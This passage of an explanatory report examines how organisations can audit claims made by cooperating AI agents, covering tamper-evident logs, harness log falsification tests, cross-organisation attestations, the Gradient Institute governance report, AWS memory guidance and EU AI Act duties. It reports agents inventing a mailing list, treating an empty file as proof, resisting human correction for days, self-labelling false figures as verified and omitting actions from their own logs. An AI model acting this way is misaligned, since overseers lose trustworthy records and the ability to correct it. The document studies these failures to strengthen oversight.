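| Time | 14:12 on 6 March | Shows which later evidence the checker could not have seen |

The entry should include the claim's wording as well as its hash, since a reworded claim has a different hash. It should also list sources where the checker found nothing, because those searches may be the only basis for the rejection.

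Organisations should keep rejected claims in a separate store that only the gate and reviewers can read. Leaving them among accepted claims would be risky, because the reader in Li and colleagues' benchmark nearly always repeated a lone false claim.

If a genuine invoice arrives later, the insurer can accept it with a link to the earlier rejection, which may have been reasonable at the time. For the same reason, He and Yu label a claim with no recorded support "unknown" rather than "false".

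Recording a checker's decisions does not make them correct. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which a checker in real use accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported. A complete record of those decisions would preserve the mistakes, though it would also help someone find them. Tiltack and colleagues have tested their rules mainly on formal models, and nobody outside the project has built the protocol yet.

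### Logs that reveal later changes

Rejections and withdrawals are useful only if nobody can quietly remove them. In an append-only log, systems can add entries but can't change or delete them. A hash chain makes it possible to check this. The hash for each entry, *e<sub>i</sub>*, also covers the hash before it:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e<sub>i</sub>*).

If someone alters entry 3, its hash changes and the later hashes no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. To detect this, someone outside the organisation can keep a copy of a recent hash, which a rewritten log would not match.

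Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric packages the record of an agent's run, including its model calls, tool calls and any human approvals, and signs the package. A separate service certifies the time. The package goes into an append-only log that combines hashes in pairs until one hash covers everything. Checking that a package is in a log of a million packages takes about 20 hashes, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Outside witnesses can co-sign the combined hash, which makes it harder for the operator to show different logs to different people.

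Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering in the tests, but it protects a record only after the software has captured and signed it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

The record may also be incomplete. NovaFabric never makes an agent wait for the logging software, so it may drop events if the local storage fills up. In tests, it captured every expected model call and every expected call through a common tool protocol, but its completeness across all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for was only about 65%, mainly because it doesn't yet capture some types of event. A write gate could instead refuse a claim until the log has stored it. This would slow the agents down, but no accepted claim would be missing from the log.

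A signed entry is an attestation. It shows which key holder made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the insurer's intake system signs the false statement that the garage invoiced £4,200, the signature will still be valid.

### Three verdicts on a claim

Organisations also make claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check such a claim until the organisation has settled four things:

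- which version of which policy applies
- which actions and dates the claim covers
- which records are needed and who writes them
- how the records will decide the result

In a constructed example, Zhao and colleagues narrow the claim to emails with attachments that one agent sent outside the firm in March. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment beforehand. The auditor uses the agent's own log, a server's log of approvals and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

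The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is supported if every email in the records complied and there is evidence that the records cover every such email. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | A person approved it four seconds before delivery, and all three logs match | It complied |
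| tx-23 | The gateway delivered it, but the complete approval log has no approval | It broke the policy, so the whole claim is contradicted |
| tx-31 | The approval log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| An extra email | The gateway lists it, but the agent's signed log does not | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The agent's log contained a confirmation for tx-23, which a user had apparently given in a chat window. It did not count because the policy required an approval from the server.

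The auditor can't treat the missing approval for tx-31 as a violation because the approval may have been in the lost log. Likewise, for the insurer's false invoice, a mailbox search that finds nothing is strong evidence only if the mailbox kept every message from that period.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on a real agent, but it would give the insurer a clear way to record uncertain results. The records do not show whether tx-31 passed or failed, yet a yes-or-no check would have to count it as one or the other.

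### What an agent's own log cannot settle

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log is never enough to show that it left nothing out. The proof compares two possible histories:

| | What the agent did | What its log contains |
|---|---|---|
| History 1 | Sent emails *a* and *b*, both approved | *a* and *b* |
| History 2 | Sent *a*, *b* and an unapproved email *c*, then omitted *c* | *a* and *b* |

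An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same entries in both histories and has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the agent signs the same two entries either way. An auditor who also has the mail gateway's log can tell the histories apart, since that log contains *c* only in history 2.

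The proof assumes that the agent may omit an action but never invents one, so it doesn't cover the fabricated work reports in the previous section. The conclusion about omissions holds even without this assumption, because the two histories are still possible. But if the agent might invent entries, its log alone isn't proof that an action took place, so establishing a contradiction would also require another record.

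Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem on aider, a working coding harness. A harness is the program that runs an agent, and it usually writes the agent's log. They gave aider a hash chain over its own log and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

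They also kept a second log, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model. An entry found only in the second log suggested an omission, and one found only in the harness's log suggested an invention or a change. Comparing the logs exposed all 28 false records. In a larger test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

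The second log also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model asked for several at once, the harness rejected the request but recorded neither the request nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one similar reason left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although each record looked complete.

Careful reading did not replace the second log. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Dai and colleagues also used an AI model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks. The model found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them, and a model from a second company gave the same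 result.

A log of messages proves what the model wrote, but not that the model was right. If the insurer's intake system falsely writes that the garage sent an invoice, both logs will contain the sentence and match. To expose the falsehood, the insurer needs a record of the event itself, such as the mail server's log.

In another test, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed software test had passed, and recorded the same report in its own log. The message log also contained it. A separate log of the programs that ran had recorded the failure, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs that had one.

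Someone who controls the second log could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues compared their second log with the model provider's copies of 708 calls and found no differences. Their tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so longer work could cause problems they did not see.

### Comparing two organisations' attestations

The insurer and the garage may not want to rely on each other's logs. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several formats for signed receipts and finds that the operator's side often holds the signing key, either in the platform that runs the agent or in a relay between the agent and the tool. In the paper's own design, the service that receives the agent's request signs the receipt, so the garage would sign receipts for requests from the insurer's agent.

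*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both organisations in a contract apply the same version of its rules to a transaction and record their verdicts in separate attestations. A shared system then compares the attestations and records any mismatch against both organisations. A mismatch shows that someone needs to investigate, but it doesn't settle who is wrong.

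Suppose the insurer attests that it received an invoice for £4,200, while the garage attests that it issued only a quote. The mismatch would expose the false invoice. But if the garage's agent copied the amount from the insurer's file, the attestations would match because the insurer's claim was being checked against itself. Each organisation therefore has to consult its own records before it attests.

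Finding a mismatch after payment may be too late, so for important actions Blycha and colleagues would let the contract require approval from both sides before the action is taken. The record of each decision contains the agent's identity, the rule and its version, the verdict, the time and a hash of the message. The message itself normally stays with the two organisations, which protects confidential details. A reviewer with only the hash can confirm which message the verdict concerned, but can't judge whether the verdict was right.

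Someone could also misuse an old attestation by reusing it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) ties each attestation to one action and gives it an expiry time, so the insurer could not use the garage's confirmation of one repair to pay for another. In *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), signatures cover the exact version of a record, and each side keeps what it needs to verify them. If the garage later disputes an attestation, it could add a counter-record that points to it, as *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes, and the original would remain available.

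Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured how well their proposal works, but they plan to test it in simulations. Part of its technical specification is still unwritten.

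## What official guidance and law require, and what organisations do

Most of the checks described so far come from researchers and small projects. Governments and suppliers have begun to publish advice on agents that work together, and in the EU the law will require some organisations to keep logs and supervise their AI systems.

The Australian government funded the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a research non-profit. The report isn't binding. It makes no policy recommendations, and its disclaimer says it does not commit the government to any course of action. For each way a group of agents can fail, it offers some possible controls and leaves the organisation to weigh their cost against the harm they might prevent.

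### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least amount of common governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trusting another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which controls every agent | The organisation knows where the agent came from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all join | The shared rules bind the agent's owner |
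| Open environments | Nobody, though some participants may adopt common standards | Whatever an organisation can verify for itself |

The insurer in the earlier invented example is in the first tier as long as only its own three systems are involved, but its intake system reads emails from garages. If a garage starts using an agent to write its quotes, an agent outside the insurer's control has joined the system, perhaps without anyone at the insurer noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may put a system in the first tier because they assume there is a person on the other side. Reid and colleagues also count a division or team with its own authority as an "organisation", so the boundary can fall within a single company.

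Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before it, so an insurer that connects its agents to a garage's agents takes on new problems and still has all its old ones.

### When one organisation controls every agent

In the first tier, the organisation has the authority to apply every control itself. The table shows the five failures that Reid and colleagues expect between agents, with examples from the insurer.

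| Failure | Example at the insurer | Some of the suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Miscommunication | The assessment system guesses a detail that the intake system left out | Fixed fields, and an instruction to ask when one is empty |
| Cascading error | The assessment system builds on the false invoice | Comparing the final result with the original task, flagging implausible values, returning to an earlier state |
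| False consensus | Several systems approve the invoice because the others did | Different models and prompts, hidden votes, shorter discussion histories |
| Drift in shared understanding | Later systems treat the invoice as established fact | Checking facts against outside sources, labelling where entries came from |
| Leaked context | One customer's details appear in another's letter | A separate context for each customer, and no more data than the task needs |

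The fourth row is closest to the shared-record problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations periodically check the facts their agents rely on against an external source. Such a check could catch the false invoice, but only if it happens before the payment system reads the file.

Their advice on permissions is stricter. An agent that is not allowed to make payments could ask one that is, and the second agent might treat the request as approved. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues want the software to check authority again at every privileged action, because an earlier agent's output does not prove that anyone authorised the action. That output does not prove that a fact is true either, so the insurer could apply the same rule to facts and look for the invoice in its mailbox immediately before each payment.

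They also suggest distinguishing generated entries from verified ones and telling agents to give the verified ones more weight. The description doesn't specify who may apply the "verified" label. At Failure-First, the agents applied it themselves, and the label made a false number more convincing. The insurer would need to allow only a program that has consulted the source to apply the label.

Another control, interpretation logging, could help explain an error afterwards. The software records both the text an agent received and what the agent inferred from it. In AI Village, such a log might have shown when a charity's refusal became "validation". But Reid and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning does not always match what it acts on, so the logged inference may be incomplete.

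The evidence for these controls is uneven. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. This supports their emphasis on fixed fields, but it doesn't measure how many of those failures fixed fields would have prevented. Reid and colleagues also repeat Kim and colleagues' finding that when two models are both wrong, they agree about 60% of the time. They attribute this figure to a comparison of over 350 models, but it came from the smaller set of 71.

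### An empty file as proof

Reid and colleagues apply their controls to the list of 93 contacts that o3 invented in AI Village. They report that when o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" in the shared file system. Other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real and searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox.

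A program that only checked whether the file existed would have confirmed the false claim. To catch it, the program would have had to open the file, or find out who had created it and what it was made from.

For this case, Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a readable log of changes to the chat and the files, in which a new export with no source would have looked odd. They also suggest labelling each file with who made it and on what evidence. They accept that neither control is a clean fix, and point out that the false belief spread even though the agents already ran on models from different companies.

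The agents' resistance to correction is harder to address. According to Reid and colleagues, current tests measure how easily an agent gives in to a wrong answer, but not how firmly it then holds to it. An organisation therefore can't assume that a clear correction from a person will work.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

In many of the controls, a person makes the final decision. Agents can produce work faster than people can review it, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers may come to trust the output too much or approve requests by reflex. Reviewers can do this for a long time before an error causes visible harm.

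They first suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. The check in the first section rejected 78 of 1,000 entries. At five minutes each, reviewing those rejections would take a clerk six and a half hours. An insurer with 2,000 entries a day would need two clerks just to review rejections.

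The second suggestion is to measure reviewers' performance by slipping known errors into their queue. Suppose the insurer plants 50 false invoices and the clerk catches 40. Her false acceptance rate is 20%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. An organisation can also use past cases. It gives people enough time to establish the right answers, then compares these with the decisions reviewers make under their normal workload.

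Planting errors deliberately is one of the most useful ideas in the report because it measures errors that a log of rejections would miss. As Reid and colleagues acknowledge, it covers only the types of error that someone thought to plant.

They also recommend testing the agents together, because agents that pass individual tests can still fail as a group. The tester might feed in a corrupted result or two contradictory answers and see whether the error spreads. For the insurer, that would mean planting a false invoice in a test copy of the claim file and tracing it through to the payment stage.

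### When several organisations take part

Once agents from different organisations work together, each organisation has its own logs and usually cannot see the others'. If a false claim crosses from one to another, nobody may be able to trace it to its origin. Reid and colleagues propose three shared controls:

- an identity system that links every agent to an owner whom the other organisations can verify
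- a shared log that reveals whether anyone has altered it
- a signature from each organisation on the record of its own agents' actions

Together, these let an investigator join the separate logs into one history. Reid and colleagues say that a signature does not prove the action took place, though it makes the record harder to disown.

Organisations can also sign matching records but disagree about what the records mean. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July. Both could sign the same record, and comparing their copies would not reveal the disagreement.

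The proposed remedy is an agreed vocabulary that defines units, dates and important terms. Each agent would also send a structured statement of how it interprets the transaction before it becomes final. This would help only if the statement spelled out the meaning, such as "18 crates on 3 July", because repeating the original fields would repeat the ambiguity. A waiting period before the transaction takes effect would give people time to notice a mismatch.

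To address attacks that spread from agent to agent, Reid and colleagues suggest tagging each piece of data or instruction with its origin and keeping the tag at every later stage. This could also help with fabricated claims, because an agent at the garage could see that a figure came from the insurer's file rather than the garage's own ledger.

In open environments, no authority can require any of this. An organisation that relies on an unknown agent's reputation may find that the agent's many endorsements all come from one agent using many identities. Counting those endorsements separately is like counting several copies of a document as separate sources. Reid and colleagues suggest linking each identity to a verified owner, but no widely trusted body yet issues such identities for agents. Their safest advice is to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile.

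### What the report leaves open

Reid and colleagues find that nobody has a good method for evaluating a whole group of agents, even within a single organisation. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, the agents adapt to each other, and each extra agent increases the number of possible situations. Simplified tests may therefore show little about how the system will behave in real use.

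Reid and colleagues also identify harms with no single cause, where several agents each take a reasonable step but together produce a bad result. Even with a complete log, nobody could point to the step that was wrong. The researchers suggest naming the people responsible in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide who should be liable and whether existing law is enough.

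Data on failures is also scarce. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that became known after a system was in use, and the most dramatic cases get the most attention. Reid and colleagues expect companies to keep less dramatic failures private to protect their reputations. No database collects the subtle errors that organisations find internally, so an insurer has little to compare its own rejection rate with.

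### Amazon's advice on agent memory

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, deals with fabricated entries more directly. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* warns that one invented fact in a shared memory can become the truth for every agent that reads it. Its advice has four main steps:

1. Before storing a statement, compare it with reference material and reject or flag it if the score is too low. For important statements, ask a second model to judge them as well.
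2. If a fabrication gets through and someone detects it later, flag or quarantine the affected entries. This includes everything the same agent wrote in that session, until someone has checked it again.
3. Notify the agents that use the memory, so that they can discard what they read.
4. Log the detection, and use the logs to adjust the thresholds and look for patterns.

AWS also recommends storing the score and the result of the check with each entry. It warns against asking a model how confident it is in its own output, because the model may sound confident about a claim it has made up. AWS's memory product marks outdated entries as invalid but keeps them available, so an investigator can trace an error back to its source.

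AWS is a vendor, and most of the steps it recommends use its own products. Its page has no test results or customer figures to show that the steps work. Some of the research in earlier sections suggests where they could fail.

The first step depends on the reference material. If the insurer gives the checker the garage's messages, the checker has a good chance of catching an invoice that none of them mention. But if the reference material includes a false document, a statement based on that document will match the reference material, as in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

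Quarantining a whole session is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which of an agent's entries depended on the false one. But it can hold back accurate entries while leaving false copies from earlier sessions in use. If the agent wrote 40 entries and one was false, someone has to check the other 39 before agents can use them again. At Failure-First, agents carried the false count through several sessions, so quarantining only the latest one would have left the original entry in place. Links between entries, as He and Yu propose, would identify the affected ones more precisely.

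The third step may be less effective than it sounds. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a notice helped much less than repairing the text in the models' context. The experiment dealt with outdated facts rather than invented ones, but it suggests the software should remove the false text instead of asking agents to ignore it.

AWS is right that an organisation that doesn't log detections cannot tell how often they occur. But the log contains only the fabrications that someone caught, so the organisation has to check a sample of accepted entries against primary sources to estimate how many were missed.

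### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider of the system | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
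| 14 | The provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against over-reliance, overriding its output and stopping it |
| 26 | The organisation that uses the system | It must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Most of these duties would have started in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

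The Act does not list car repair claims as a high-risk use, so the insurer's three systems would probably fall outside these rules. A system that complies could still accept the false invoice. Article 12 requires a log of events but not a source for every statement, and a log can accurately record that a system entered an invoice that never existed. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the log if other systems rely on the entry for longer.

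None of the three articles expressly requires one AI system to verify information it receives from another, but Article 15 of the Act does require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. A false entry by another agent is such an error, though the article does not prescribe a particular check. Article 26 also makes organisations responsible for ensuring that the input data they control is relevant, but not that it is true.

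The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. This duty could apply to the false invoice if it is in a named customer's file, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and whether or not the system is high-risk.

### Standards for AI agents

Reid and colleagues list several standards that organisations can use to assess their AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST cover risk. These apply to AI in general, while AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents. According to Reid and colleagues, it requires logging the full chain of agents' actions.

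For advice on individual agents, they recommend Singapore's framework for agentic AI, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, and a list of the main security risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. They conclude that evaluating several agents together still needs its own standards. Suppliers may also adopt incompatible standards for identity and other shared services, which would make it harder for two organisations to combine their logs.

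### What organisations do in practice

In November 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a survey which found that 36% of UK business leaders cross-check AI output with a different AI tool. It also found that 29% verify output most of the time and 31% only occasionally, and that 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading.

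GWI, a market research company, carried out the survey. Woollacott does not give the sample size or the exact question, so the 36% is hard to interpret. The 36% could include managers who ask a second chatbot and then consult the source, as well as those who rely on the second chatbot alone. The article also describes 26% as "more than half" when reporting financial losses, so at least one of its statements is wrong.

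The second tool may also approve the first one's mistake, and the survey figures don't show how many managers give the second tool the original document to check against.

Employees seem to check AI answers less than managers would like. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reports on a survey of 2,000 UK workers, in which 24% verified AI answers before using them and 39% had acted on answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. O'Reilly, a learning company, commissioned the survey and recommends more training.

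Other companies have added human review. In a survey by the employment company Globalization Partners, 23% of executives had total confidence in the accuracy of AI output, and most workers said they were spending more time checking and editing AI-assisted work (Help Net Security, *The AI oversight paradox*, 2026). The extra time may not improve the checks, especially if the workload grows faster.

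These three surveys mainly concern people who read an AI system's output. IBM's survey of 1,667 senior AI leaders in 33 countries comes closer to covering agents that act on their own. IT-Online's *CAIOs see where AI creates value, but don't decide investments* (2026) reports that 48% said their agents start and carry out actions across workflows. Although 73% had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, only 61% said the rules on who or what may make a decision were clear and consistently applied. Three quarters said governance, risk or compliance delayed AI-driven action, which may create pressure to relax the checks.

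The UK results are similar but less certain. In IT Pro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*, 42% of UK respondents said their organisations did not clearly define or consistently apply limits on AI. Only 100 respondents were from the UK, so even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to just over half. IBM also has an interest in the conclusion that companies need more AI and more advice on governing it, because it sells both.

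The insurer cannot use percentages like these to work out how many entries its checks should reject, or how many of those rejections will be mistaken. The interviews by Reid and colleagues show more about how some companies design their systems. In mid-2026, companies mostly used internal agents for work that a person could review or, for code, a program could test. For customers, some used narrow agents that answer from retrieved documents and refuse when they find no relevant source. When one of these agents hands a task to another, it usually passes on the whole original request, so the second agent can read what the customer wrote instead of relying on a summary. Access to the original request would have helped the insurer's assessment system.

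Reid and colleagues also name Nemo, a system at the insurer Allianz that assesses, verifies and resolves simple claims within set procedures. They don't describe the checks or report how many claims Nemo rejects.

The most detailed published figures in the earlier sections come from much smaller operations, such as Waites's engine and Takase's calligraphy business. Waites and Takase both described their procedures in enough detail for readers to see what was counted. A larger organisation could do the same without revealing customers' data by publishing the number of entries it checked, the number it rejected and the results of comparing a sample of each group with primary sources.
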